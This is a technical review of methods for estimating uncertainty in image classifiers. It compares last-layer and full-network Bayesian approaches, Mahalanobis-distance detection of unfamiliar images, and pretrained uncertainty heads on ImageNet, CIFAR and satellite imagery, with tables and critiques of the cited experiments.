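The Laplace results on ImageNet come from a weak version of the method. Chun and colleagues used a diagonal curvature matrix there because of limited resources, although they used last-layer KFAC on CIFAR-10. The KFAC matrices for the last layer of a ResNet-50 are small enough that memory alone needn't prevent their use.

Last-layer Laplace usually leaves accuracy almost unchanged, but here accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 69.8%. One possible cause is that the curvature was computed from too few images. The curvature is a sum over training images, so using 10,000 images instead of the 1.28 million that trained the classifier makes it about 128 times smaller. Without a correction, the Gaussian over the weights becomes much too wide, and the sampled heads make more mistakes. Baumann and colleagues multiplied their curvature by a constant to avoid this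 problem. A poorly chosen prior precision could have the same effect.

The paper reports an AUPR of 0.13% for Laplace on correct answers, which can't be correct. At an accuracy of 69.8%, even the worst possible ranking, with every wrong answer placed first, would score about 48%. Laplace's AUROC of 0.492 suggests a nearly random ranking, for which the AUPR should be close to 70%. That is still a poor result, but not the almost perfectly backwards ranking that 0.13% would imply.

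With last-layer KFAC on CIFAR-10, the differences are much smaller. The table shows the AUROC when each method uses its confidence as the score.

| Method | Errors | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.902 | 0.842 | 0.824 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.908 | 0.874 | 0.836 |
| ETN | 0.918 | 0.886 | 0.844 |

ETN still leads in all three columns, but it beats Laplace at predicting errors by only 0.016. Even this comparison is limited, because Laplace was again fitted on only 5% of the training images, or 2,500.

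The other baselines on ImageNet may also have performed poorly because of their settings. The deep ensemble had an accuracy of 27%, which doesn't make it a fair test of the method, since ensembles normally improve accuracy. Its three members each trained on the same 10,000 images in a different order, and probably overfitted. Chun and colleagues also selected the version of each baseline with the highest accuracy on the images used for fitting, which can favor overfitted versions, whereas they selected the version of ETN with the lowest loss. They report extensive tuning for one especially poor baseline, but these results don't show how well the others would do with equally careful tuning.

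Laplace's strongest result, its AUROC on unfamiliar images, seems to conflict with its last place on corrupted images in the earlier version of the benchmark. However, the two tests used different curvature matrices and different amounts of data. Drawings also differ from ordinary photographs in different ways than mildly blurred photographs do, and Laplace may be better at detecting some of these differences than others. Its drop in accuracy matters less for spotting unfamiliar images, because a user can still take the answers from the original classifier.

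Simpler methods based on the features are also competitive at detecting unfamiliar images. When Chun and colleagues averaged results over the three sets of unfamiliar ImageNet images, the Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUPR than ETN (87.5% compared with 84.8%) but a lower AUROC (0.775 compared with 0.799).

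## Whether uncertainty in the last layer is enough

A Gaussian over the last layer's weights leaves out uncertainty about the backbone's weights, and therefore about the features. According to *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026), this makes last-layer methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty over the last layer with uncertainty over all layers and found no practical difference. The papers' evidence conflicts less than their conclusions do.

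### Linearising the whole network or only the last layer

To make every weight uncertain while keeping the mathematics simple, one can replace the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights $\hat\theta$. For a network with a single output,

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\hat\theta)+J(x)\,(\theta-\hat\theta),$$

where $J(x)$ lists the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1, the network's outputs form a Gaussian process, which means that its outputs for any set of images are jointly Gaussian. The kernel is the function that gives the prior covariance between the outputs for two images $x$ and $x'$:

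$$k(x,x')=J(x)\cdot J(x').$$

This kernel is the neural tangent kernel when $J$ covers all the weights. If $J$ covers only the last layer's weights, $J$ equals the feature vector $\phi(x)$, so the kernel is the inner product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$. The neural tangent kernel adds a similar term to this inner product for each earlier layer.

After training, the variance of the output for a new image is

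$$k(x,x)-k_x^\top\,(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\,k_x .$$

Here $K$ holds the kernel between every pair of training images, $k_x$ holds the kernel between the new image and each training image, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise.

The toy dog on wheels shows what the extra terms can add. The earlier example had a feature for wheels. Now suppose the backbone has only one feature, $h=\max(0,\,a_1x_1+a_2x_2)$, where $x_1$ responds to dogs and $x_2$ to wheels, and the output is $bh$. The trained weights are $a_1=1$, $a_2=0$ and $b=1$, so the feature ignores wheels. The only training image is $(1,0)$, and the noise variance is 0.1.

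| Image | Feature | Variance, last layer only | Variance, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (1, 0) | 1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Dog on wheels (1, 3) | 1 | 0.091 | 9.095 |

The last-layer variance is the same for both images because their features are the same. When all the weights are uncertain, the dog on wheels gets a much larger variance, because the training data don't constrain $a_2$. A different value of $a_2$ would have fitted the training image equally well but given a different output for the dog on wheels.

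The drawback is the amount of computation required. For ImageNet-1k, the matrix $K$ has 1.6 trillion entries, or 6.6 terabytes at 32-bit precision, even for a single output. The last-layer version can instead use a matrix with one row and column per feature, which takes 17 MB for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features.

### Four sampling methods on the last layer and on the whole network

In an early test of whether the other layers matter, Brosse and colleagues compared last-layer and full-network versions of Monte Carlo dropout, the bootstrap, SGD and SGLD. Each method collects many samples of the weights and averages their predictions, and none is a Laplace approximation. The bootstrap retrains on random redraws of the training set. SGD keeps training from the trained weights and saves a copy after each epoch, and SGLD does the same but adds Gaussian noise to every step.

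The table gives the AURC on CIFAR-100 (lower is better). The full-network versions were also less accurate, so to correct for this, the table includes the excess AURC, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Method | AURC, last layer | AURC, whole network | Excess, last layer | Excess, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Bootstrap | 0.092 | 0.102 | 0.043 | 0.047 |
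| SGD | 0.091 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| SGLD | 0.092 | 0.109 | 0.044 | 0.050 |

Brosse and colleagues found that the last-layer versions had a 6% to 19% advantage in AURC. For SGD, the bootstrap and SGLD, more than half of this gap comes from differences in accuracy, but the last-layer versions are still slightly better after a correction for accuracy. The ordinary softmax network had an AURC of 0.093 and an excess AURC of 0.044, and no version was much better.

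Calibration on CIFAR-100 favoured the whole network, at least for SGD. Its ECE was 0.096, compared with 0.18 for the last-layer version.

MNIST was the exception for AURC, with all four full-network versions doing better than their last-layer counterparts. Dropout's AURC, for example, fell from 0.00087 to 0.00048. Brosse and colleagues suspect that many different sets of features are good enough for such an easy task, so full-network methods can explore them without losing accuracy. On a hard task, small changes to the backbone's weights quickly make the features worse. The width of the last layer could also explain the exception. The MNIST network had only 20 features, compared with 512 for the CIFAR network, so its last layer had far fewer weights to represent uncertainty.

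The ImageNet experiment is weaker evidence than it may look. Brosse and colleagues couldn't apply the uncertainty methods to the full network because the backbone was too large, so they froze it, added one to three dense layers on top, and made only those layers uncertain. With dropout, the AURC was 0.097 with one layer, 0.092 with two and 0.093 with three. The plain classifier also improved, from 0.135 with one layer to 0.103 with two, so the small gain with dropout need not come from the extra uncertainty. The experiment shows that a deeper uncertain head adds little, but it doesn't test uncertainty in the backbone.

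### The random-matrix argument

Wilson and colleagues first compared the two kernels in theory, using random matrix theory, which describes very large matrices with random entries. They scored each kernel by its Bayes free energy, the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so lower is better. They considered networks with random, untrained weights and let the number of training points and the width of every layer grow together in a fixed ratio.

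If the layers are very wide relative to the number of training points, both kernels can reach the lowest possible free energy. The last-layer kernel does worse only when the training points far outnumber the features. The neural tangent kernel can still reach the minimum then, but the last-layer kernel's free energy grows without limit as the label noise goes to zero, because a linear function of, for example, 2,048 features can't match millions of arbitrary labels exactly. This is common in practice. Wilson and colleagues note that a ResNet-50 on ImageNet has about 626 training images per feature.

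They then trained small networks and recomputed the free energy during training. The gap closed, and the last-layer kernel ended up with the lower free energy. To see why, let $r$ be the difference between the labels and the network's predictions on the training data. Up to a constant, the free energy is

$$\tfrac12\,r^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}r+\tfrac12\log\det(K+\sigma^2I).$$

Training drives $r$ to nearly zero, so the first term disappears. The second term is at least as large for the neural tangent kernel as for the last-layer kernel, because the neural tangent kernel is the last-layer kernel plus terms that are never negative in any direction.

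I think the closing of the gap is therefore weak evidence about uncertainty. When both kernels use the same prior variance, as in most of these experiments, the last-layer kernel must score better once the network fits its training data. Having no uncertainty at all would score better still. With one perfectly fitted training point and a noise variance of 0.001, the second term falls from 0.35 at a kernel value of 2 to about 0 at a value of 1 and −3.45 at a value of 0.

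The theorem for untrained networks is limited in a different way because it assumes that the labels are random numbers unrelated to the inputs. The minimum free energy per training point, about 1.42, is the entropy of those random labels, and a kernel can reach this minimum without assigning higher variance to unfamiliar images. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions keep the theory from applying directly to networks trained on realistic data, so their experiments are stronger evidence than the theory.

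### How LinearSampling works

A fair experiment needs the same approximation for both kernels. Otherwise, a crude approximation of the full-network posterior could make the extra layers look useless. Wilson and colleagues wrote an algorithm called LinearSampling for this purpose:

1. Choose which weights are uncertain, either all of them or only the last layer's, and linearise the trained network in those weights.
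2. Draw starting values for the weights from a Gaussian centred on their trained values.
3. Run gradient descent on the linearised network with a squared-error loss. For regression the targets are the labels, and for classification they are the trained network's own logits.
4. Save the result and repeat from step 2, usually ten times in all.
5. For a new image, use the disagreement between the saved networks as its uncertainty.

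Gradient descent removes the part of each random start that changes the outputs on the training images and leaves the rest. In the wheel example, the wheel weight $a_2$ would keep its random starting value, because the training image has no wheels. The saved networks would therefore give the same output for the dog but different outputs for the dog on wheels. Wilson and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the results are exact samples from the Gaussian process with zero label noise.

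In the last-layer version, if there are more training images than features, the data may constrain every direction of the layer, and enough training would then bring all the samples to the same weights. But a few epochs of gradient descent hardly move the weights along the many directions in which a trained network's features barely vary. The samples therefore still differ along those directions, by an amount that depends partly on when training stops.

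### Results from small regressions to ImageNet

The last-layer version had a better NLL than the full-network version on seven of nine regression datasets from the UCI repository, a standard collection of mostly small tables. Most of the differences were within the variation between runs. The largest clear difference was on a dataset about songs, where the last-layer version had an NLL of 0.397 and the full-network version had 0.646.

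For image classifiers, Wilson and colleagues scored each image by the variance of the probability of its predicted class. The table gives the AUROC for ResNet-50 networks. The OOD test compares correctly classified images with images from another dataset.

| Trained on | Test | Last layer | Whole network | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Errors | 0.922 | 0.906 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | OOD (CIFAR-100) | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.909 |
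| CIFAR-100 | Errors | 0.826 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-100 | OOD (CIFAR-10) | 0.838 | 0.792 | 0.797 |
| ImageNet | Errors | 0.811 | 0.813 | – |
| ImageNet | OOD (plants) | 0.773 | 0.796 | – |

Neither linearised version is consistently better, and the choice of score can reverse the result. With mutual information instead of variance, the last layer was better at detecting the plants, with an AUROC of 0.918 compared with 0.895.

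The last-layer version needed much less time and memory. On ImageNet it took about 11 hours and 15 GB of memory, while the full-network version took 22 hours and 66 GB. On CIFAR-10 it took 34 seconds, compared with almost eight minutes for the full-network version and 48 hours for the ensemble.

Wilson and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.823 ± 0.025 with uncertainty in the last layer only and 0.842 ± 0.015 with uncertainty in the whole network, so the difference could be due to chance. The last-layer version took 0.26 hours, compared with 2.55 for the whole network.

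Wilson and colleagues report that deep ensembles were the strongest method where they ran them, but they left ensembles out on ImageNet because of the compute required. The results in the table above are more mixed, but with mutual information as the score, the ensemble beat both linearised versions at detecting unfamiliar images for ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

That result bears on the paper's broader conclusion that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves. Linearising the whole network covers only small changes to one set of features, while the members of an ensemble learn different features from different starting weights. The ensemble's lead suggests that some uncertainty does come from the features, and that a linear approximation around one trained network misses it.

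The method used to approximate the last-layer posterior can matter more than whether the other layers are included. On CIFAR-100, with variance as the uncertainty score, a last-layer Laplace approximation with KFAC detected errors with an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.826 for last-layer LinearSampling. With mutual information as the score, the two were nearly equal, at 0.842 and 0.856.

### Projecting the earlier layers onto the features

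Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues try to recover some of the missing variance at the cost of a last-layer method. Let $g(x)$ be the derivatives of the output with respect to all the earlier weights. They look for a matrix $A$ that predicts these derivatives from the features, by minimising

$$\sum_n\bigl\lVert g(x_n)-A\,\phi(x_n)\bigr\rVert^2$$

over the training images. They then replace $g(x)$ with $A\phi(x)$ in the neural tangent kernel, which becomes $\phi(x)^\top(I+A^\top A)\,\phi(x')$. With $\Phi$ holding one row of features per training image, the variance for a new image is

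$$\phi^\top\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top\Phi+(I+A^\top A)^{-1}\Bigr)^{-1}\phi .$$

An ordinary Bayesian last layer has $I$ in place of $(I+A^\top A)^{-1}$. The paper's central guarantee is that the new variance is at least as large as the old one, which follows because $A^\top A$ is positive semidefinite.

The projection can only reproduce uncertainty about the earlier layers that can be predicted from the features. The method still uses a posterior over the last layer, with a wider prior whose width varies by direction, so the variance depends on the image only through $\phi$. In the wheel example, $I+A^\top A$ equals 2, and the variance is 0.095 for both the dog and the dog on wheels. This matches the full-network variance for the dog, but the full-network variance for the dog on wheels is 9.095.

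Its experiments still show consistent gains over an ordinary Bayesian last layer. On five UCI regression datasets, the NLL fell by between 0.03 and 0.29. On a wine dataset, the AUROC for distinguishing unfamiliar white wines from familiar red wines rose from 0.88 to 0.96. The table shows the results for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | NLL | ECE | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
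|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian last layer | 0.58 | 0.046 | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.02 |
| With projected earlier layers | 0.56 | 0.029 | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.57 | 0.044 | 0.84 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.00 |

The improvements in OOD detection were only slightly larger than the standard errors. The gain was larger in a test where a program had to explore to find a high reward that was rarely available. The projected version lost less than half as much reward as the ordinary last layer at every level of difficulty. Too little variance hurts performance in that kind of task because the program stops exploring too early.

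### Gaussian processes inside the frozen network

GAPA (Bergna et al., 2026) replaces a frozen network's activation functions with Gaussian processes. It runs the training images through the network and stores the vectors that enter the activation functions at one or more layers. To save memory, it clusters these vectors and keeps only the cluster centres.

For a new image, GAPA finds the 50 stored vectors nearest to the image's own vector $z$ at that layer. A Gaussian process then gives each unit a variance that grows with the distance from the stored vectors. With a single stored vector, a length scale of 1 and a maximum variance of 1, the variance at distance $d$ is

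$$1-e^{-d^2}.$$

This is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, 0.22 at 0.5 and 0.98 at 2.

Each unit's average output doesn't change, because the Gaussian process has the original activation function as its prior mean and is fitted to values of that function.

The variances then pass through the rest of the network in the same forward pass. A linear layer with weights $W_{ij}$ turns input variances $v_j$ into output variances $\sum_jW_{ij}^2v_j$, and an activation function multiplies the variance by the square of its slope. Both rules ignore correlations between units. Each logit keeps its original mean and gains a variance. The predicted class stays the same, but the averaged probabilities can change. On MNIST, accuracy stayed at 97.8% while NLL rose from 0.068 to about 0.073.

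Unlike the projection method, GAPA can separate two images with the same final features if their activations differ at the layer where it measures distance. For example, if a middle layer responds to wheels and later layers discard that response, the toy dog's activations at the middle layer are still far from the vectors stored there.

The table shows results for two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the unfamiliar data. VaLLA is a more elaborate approximation to the full-network Laplace posterior. The last column is the total test time for ResNet-56.

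| Method | AUROC, ResNet-44 | AUROC, ResNet-56 | NLL, ResNet-44 | NLL, ResNet-56 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.885 | 0.924 | 0.275 | 0.252 | 0.9 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.895 | 0.934 | 0.237 | 0.213 | 1.2 |
| Full-network Laplace, KFAC | 0.855 | 0.917 | 0.213 | 0.193 | 4.1 |
| Full-network Laplace, sampled | 0.899 | 0.944 | 0.200 | 0.185 | 2,840 |
| VaLLA | 0.928 | 0.960 | 0.201 | 0.188 | 364 |
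| GAPA | 0.931 | 0.953 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 3.3 |

GAPA detected the house numbers better than last-layer Laplace on both networks, but its NLL on ResNet-56 was worse. Of the three full-network Laplace methods, KFAC made OOD detection worse than using only the last layer, while the other two, which are slower and more exact, made it better. Full-network uncertainty can therefore be better or worse than last-layer uncertainty, depending on how crudely one approximates the full network.

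On three large regression datasets, GAPA had the lowest NLL of the methods compared. On taxi journeys, for example, its NLL was 3.11, against 3.73 for last-layer Laplace. The 2025 version by Bergna and colleagues put a separate one-dimensional Gaussian process on each unit of the first layer. When they also tuned the variances on labelled data, this version had an NLL of 3.27 on the taxi data, against 3.72 for last-layer Laplace in that comparison. Adding uncertainty at the first layer can therefore be useful too, although a one-dimensional process can't detect an unusual combination of values that are each ordinary.

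GAPA's main drawback is the memory it needs. Storing 100,000 vectors of 3,072 numbers at 32-bit precision takes 1.2 GB per layer. The best layer to use is also not settled. In a test on a language model, later layers generally worked better, but performance dropped noticeably in the middle of the network.

### Why a larger variance need not give a better ranking

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that the last layer gives too little variance compared with their kernel. Wilson and colleagues find that the missing variance makes little difference to most scores. Both can be right, because doubling every variance, for example, would leave the ranking of the images, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. The extra variance improves the ranking only if it goes disproportionately to images that the model gets wrong or that are unlike its training data, and the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

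Rescaling can also correct variances that are too small overall. Wilson and colleagues tuned the scale of each method's variance on validation data in their UCI experiments. They found no benefit from the other layers, even on some of the datasets where Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues found that the projection improved the NLL. Part of the projection's benefit may therefore come from a wider prior rather than from information about the earlier layers. Comparing the projection with an ordinary last layer whose prior variance was tuned equally carefully would help settle this.

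The disagreement is harder to dismiss for OOD detection, where using the whole network sometimes improved the ranking itself. The clearest cases involve small networks. For a two-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, Bergna and colleagues used mutual information to detect handwritten digits and report an AUROC of 0.717 for last-layer Laplace and 0.970 for full-network Laplace, both with KFAC. Wilson and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction for LeNet, an early convolutional network, with 0.887 for the last layer and 0.946 for the whole network. When they trained the larger ResNet-9 on the same images, the scores were closer, at 0.965 and 0.977.

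This fits the MNIST exception that Brosse and colleagues found. Small networks usually have few features, so their last layer represents less about an image. For a backbone with 768 features or more, I would expect the last layer to lose less, and I would start with it for predicting errors. If unfamiliar images are the main concern, I would also test a method that uses distances inside the network, such as GAPA.

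### Backbones trained for a different task

In the image experiments by Wilson and colleagues, the task's own labels shaped both the features and the last layer. A general backbone such as DINOv2 learned its features from other images and without those labels, so the results may not carry over. Their GPT-2 experiment comes closest, since the model learned from general text before they fine-tuned it on film reviews. The full-network version did slightly better there, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

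The difference could go in either direction. Pretraining on a large and varied set of images may constrain the features more than the labels of one task could, which would leave less uncertainty in the features for a last-layer method to miss. But the features may leave out details that matter only for the new task.

Linearising the whole network is also harder to justify for a reused backbone. The Laplace approximation assumes that the trained weights minimise the loss on the new task, but most of the weights are in the backbone and minimise the pretraining loss instead. A few thousand X-rays also constrain the backbone's 86 million weights very weakly, so a posterior based on the X-rays alone would keep nearly all of its prior variance in most directions. Adding the curvature from the pretraining images would narrow the posterior, but users rarely have those images, and a weight that pretraining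 determined precisely may still be a poor choice for X-rays.

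## How the frozen features limit the estimate

Any head gives two images the same uncertainty if the backbone gives them the same features, and this puts a ceiling on OOD detection. Suppose a share $c$ of the unfamiliar images have features that follow the same distribution as those of ordinary images, and the other unfamiliar images have completely different features. Any score orders the first group against ordinary images no better than chance, so the best possible AUROC is

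$$(1-c)\times1+c\times\tfrac12=1-\frac c2 .$$

If $c$ is 30%, the ceiling is 0.85, and a better head can't raise it.

Exactly equal features are rare, but nearly equal ones cause almost the same problem. A head could separate them only if its output changed steeply over a short distance. It would need examples to learn where to change, and the ordinary training images contain none.

### Feature collapse

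Feature collapse happens when a backbone maps unfamiliar images to the same features as familiar ones. Ordinary training allows this because the cross-entropy loss rewards only features that help separate the training classes. In the two-feature Laplace example, the toy dog on wheels got a probability of 0.73 only because one feature responded to wheels. If the backbone dropped that feature, the toy would get 0.88, the same as an ordinary dog.

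Some methods, such as SNGP (spectral-normalised Gaussian process) and DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), try to prevent collapse while the backbone trains. Both use spectral normalisation, which limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. SNGP then uses a Gaussian process as the output layer, while DDU estimates how densely the training images fill the region around a feature vector.

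In a residual network, where each block adds a correction $g(h)$ to its input $h$, this limit also stops the block from merging two inputs. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c<1$, it can cancel at most a share $c$ of the difference between $h$ and $h'$:

$$(1-c)\lVert h-h'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert h+g(h)-h'-g(h')\rVert\;\le\;(1+c)\lVert h-h'\rVert .$$

The guarantee weakens with depth. With $c=0.5$, ten blocks could still shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size. The guarantee also applies to distances between pixel values, and a good classifier should ignore many pixel differences, such as those caused by a change in lighting. The approach still seems to work well in practice. Gillis and Trappenberg place DDU and two related methods, DUQ and DUE, in the top tier for OOD detection, with little computation needed.

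None of this helps with a frozen backbone. Spectral normalisation acts on the weights during training, and applying it to a finished network would change the features and the predictions. A head also can't restore detail that the features have lost. A user can only look for that detail in an earlier layer (as GAPA does) or in the features of a second backbone.

### Mahalanobis distance on frozen features

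When unfamiliar images have unusual features, a density score can detect them without any change to the backbone. DDU estimates density with a mixture of Gaussians, but Müller and Hein (2025) write in *Mahalanobis++* that attempts to apply such mixtures after training have not yet succeeded at ImageNet scale. The Mahalanobis distance is simpler because all classes share one covariance matrix.

A version that needs no labels measures the distance from the mean of all the training features. Let $a_i$ be the component of $\phi-\mu$ along the $i$-th principal direction of the training features, and $\lambda_i$ their variance in that direction. The score is

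$$(\phi-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu)=\sum_i\frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

A component of 2 adds 1 to the score if the variance is 4, but 400 if the variance is 0.01.

Under KFAC, the logit variance in a last-layer Laplace approximation contains the term $\phi^\top\tilde F^{-1}\phi$, which is very similar to the Mahalanobis distance. It measures distance from zero instead of from the mean, and the prior limits how much a direction with little variance can contribute. A user who wants only OOD warnings can use the Mahalanobis distance directly.

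Müller and Hein tested the class-based Mahalanobis distance on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, it missed 42.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average, compared with 52.7% for softmax confidence.

The results behind this average differ widely between backbones. NINCO is a set of unfamiliar images that its creators checked to make sure none contained ImageNet classes. The distance missed 31.3% of these images with a ViT-Base and 58.2% with SwinV2-B, even though SwinV2-B classifies more accurately (87.1% against 84.5%).

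Müller and Hein trace this to the lengths of the feature vectors. Suppose the features of one class have an average length of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, while those of another have an average length of 20 and a standard deviation of 2. If both classes have the same number of images, the shared standard deviation is 1.46. An unfamiliar image whose features lie 3 units to the side of the first class's mean is six of that class's standard deviations away, but only about two shared standard deviations, so the detector accepts it.

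Dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance fixes most of this. In the example, both classes then have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the image is again about five standard deviations away. On SwinV2-B, the share of missed NINCO images fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. The average over all 44 models and five datasets fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and only three models got worse.

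Plain black or single-colour images produce short feature vectors, so the uncorrected distance often classed them as ordinary photographs. It failed 10 of 17 simple tests of this sort with SwinV2-B and 14 with a CLIP model, but none after normalisation.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, generalise the correction to $\phi/\lVert\phi\rVert^{\beta}$, where $\beta=0$ leaves the features unchanged and $\beta=1$ scales them all to length one. The best $\beta$ varied widely between backbones and test sets. They choose it using only ordinary images, from the number of directions in which the features vary locally and how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. Over twelve transformers, the share of missed images was 37.2% with plain features, 36.0% with normalised ones and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$.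 Choosing $\beta$ gains little over normalisation on average, so normalisation alone is a reasonable default.

### How a pretrained MLP head transfers to other datasets

An MLP head also has difficulty with new images because it learned what makes an image hard from one set of labels. Kirchhof and colleagues trained their head on ImageNet-21k with a frozen ViT-Base and applied it unchanged to twelve other datasets. The table compares the head with the entropy of the original 21,000-class classifier, using R-AUROC, which measures how well uncertainty predicts a wrong nearest neighbour.

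| Dataset | MLP head | Classifier entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k (training data) | 0.791 | 0.798 |
| Caltech 101 (objects) | 0.758 | 0.808 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.740 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.739 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.691 | 0.697 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.659 | 0.679 |
| Describable Textures | 0.649 | 0.610 |
| CUB 200 (birds) | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Stanford Online Products | 0.607 | 0.591 |
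| Cars 196 | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| Treeversity (plants) | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.495 | 0.524 |

The two columns are never more than 0.05 apart, and their correlation over the twelve new datasets is 0.95, so the head does poorly on the same datasets as the entropy. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the head transfers to datasets close to ImageNet-21k. On SVHN, where the task is to tell digits apart, it does no better than guessing. The head learned which photographs of objects are hard to name, which is little help in recognizing when a 3 looks like an 8.

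These results don't show whether the features or the pretraining labels are the main limit, because both estimates use the same features and depend on the same 21,000 classes. The features also determine which neighbours are wrong, so a weak backbone changes the test as well as the estimate.

### The satellite study

Kondylatos and colleagues studied a larger change of subject, from everyday photographs to satellite and aerial images. They trained Vision Transformer classifiers in four sizes, from Tiny to Large, on satellite and aerial images, then froze them and fitted MLP heads with the ranking loss. They compared these with the ImageNet backbones and heads that Kirchhof and colleagues had published. All the main experiments used ordinary red, green and blue channels.

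| Dataset | Region | Width of one pixel | Task | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | Europe | 10 m | Land use | Training, testing |
| Flair | France | 20 cm | Land cover | Training, testing |
| MLRSNet | Worldwide | 10 cm to 10 m | Types of scene | Testing |
| Woody | Chile | 50 cm | Tree species | Testing |
| Waititu | New Zealand | 50 cm | Invasive trees | Testing |
| MARIDA | Worldwide | 10 m | Floating debris at sea | Testing |

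A satellite image usually shows several classes at once, so "the neighbour has the same class" is no longer a clear test, and Kondylatos and colleagues used several versions of it. The strictest version for labelled scenes requires the neighbour to contain every class in the image. Others use the share of matching classes or compare the layout of classes across the image. Some versions give a degree of agreement instead of a yes or no, so the researchers replaced AUROC with the coefficient of predictive ability (CPA), which extends AUROC to such outcomes and still gives a random ranking a score of 0.5.

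Heads trained on satellite or aerial images beat both chance and the ImageNet heads on almost every dataset and measure. The ImageNet heads did worse than chance. The exception was the most lenient test, which requires only one shared class. Almost every neighbour passes that test, so there are very few failures to predict.

The satellite heads worked well on new places and subjects. The head trained on France gave the best results for Chile and New Zealand, and heads trained only on land images also worked on the sea images in MARIDA. Merging BigEarthNet's 19 classes into five did not worsen the results, and the two smaller transformers did better with the coarse labels.

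Kondylatos and colleagues also tested whether the heads could predict the losses of separately trained models. They removed the most uncertain images step by step and measured the average loss on the rest, which should fall if the heads predict loss well. It generally fell with the satellite heads, except on Flair, where the ImageNet head did best. When they used each image's worst pixel loss instead of its average, the satellite heads worked on Flair and the ImageNet head failed. The change is plausible, since one difficult corner can make an image hard, but they made it after seeing the first result.

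In another test, Kondylatos and colleagues used BigEarthNet images that the dataset's creators had set aside because of clouds, shadows or snow. The Flair heads gave these images higher uncertainty than clean ones, but the ImageNet heads did not. The satellite heads still showed no sign of measuring how unfamiliar an image was. The BigEarthNet head gave its lowest uncertainties to MARIDA's images of the sea, which is very different from the land it was trained on.

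### The effect of image resolution

Kondylatos and colleagues tested the effect of resolution by shrinking the BigEarthNet images from 120 pixels on each side to 60, 30 and 16, and training a new ViT-Large and a new head at each size. Training at full size gave the best uncertainty estimates for the four sharper datasets (Flair, Woody, Waititu and MLRSNet). For BigEarthNet and MARIDA, 60 or 30 pixels were enough. At 16 pixels, the estimates got worse on nearly every dataset.

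They then shrank the Flair test images by factors from 2 to 32. The heads trained on sharper images did better until the factor reached 8, where their lead disappeared. Beyond that, the heads trained on coarser images did better. Kondylatos and colleagues conclude that a pixel should cover a similar area of ground in training and in use.

The number of pixels per image fits this result better than the ground area each pixel covers. Shrunk by a factor of 16, the Flair images are 32 pixels wide, close to the width of the 30-pixel BigEarthNet images. Each Flair pixel is then 3.2 metres wide, which is closer to the 10 metres of the full-size BigEarthNet images than to the 40 metres of the 30-pixel ones, so matching by ground area would favour the full-size head. The heads may depend on how blurred the image is, regardless of its scale on the ground.

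The experiment also can't separate the effect of the head from that of the features, because each resolution had its own backbone. The classifiers got worse too. Their F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels, fell from 73.8% at full size to 60.3% at 16 pixels.

### Whether the head or the features caused the gap

Kondylatos and colleagues attribute the ImageNet heads' failure to the heads alone. They argue that ImageNet features worked about as well as satellite features for finding neighbours with matching classes, so the features transfer equally well and the difference in uncertainty must come from the heads.

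This doesn't follow, because they changed the backbone and the head together:

| | Head trained on photographs | Head trained on satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet backbone | Worse than chance | Not tested |
| Satellite backbone | Not tested | Mostly better than chance |

A backbone's features can be good for finding neighbours but poor for predicting which neighbours are bad. If the features carry no information about thin cloud, for example, the backbone may still match forests with forests very well, but a head fitted to those features can't account for the cloud in its uncertainty estimate.

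In the study's results on BigEarthNet, the share of neighbours with all the right classes rose from 52.6% with ViT-Tiny to 71.6% with ViT-Large, but the CPA for predicting failures fell from 0.657 to 0.607. The classifiers' F1 score stayed near 73%. CPA may have fallen partly because the failures that remain with a better backbone are probably harder to predict. Still, equal neighbour scores for two backbones are only weak evidence that their features contain equal information about uncertainty.

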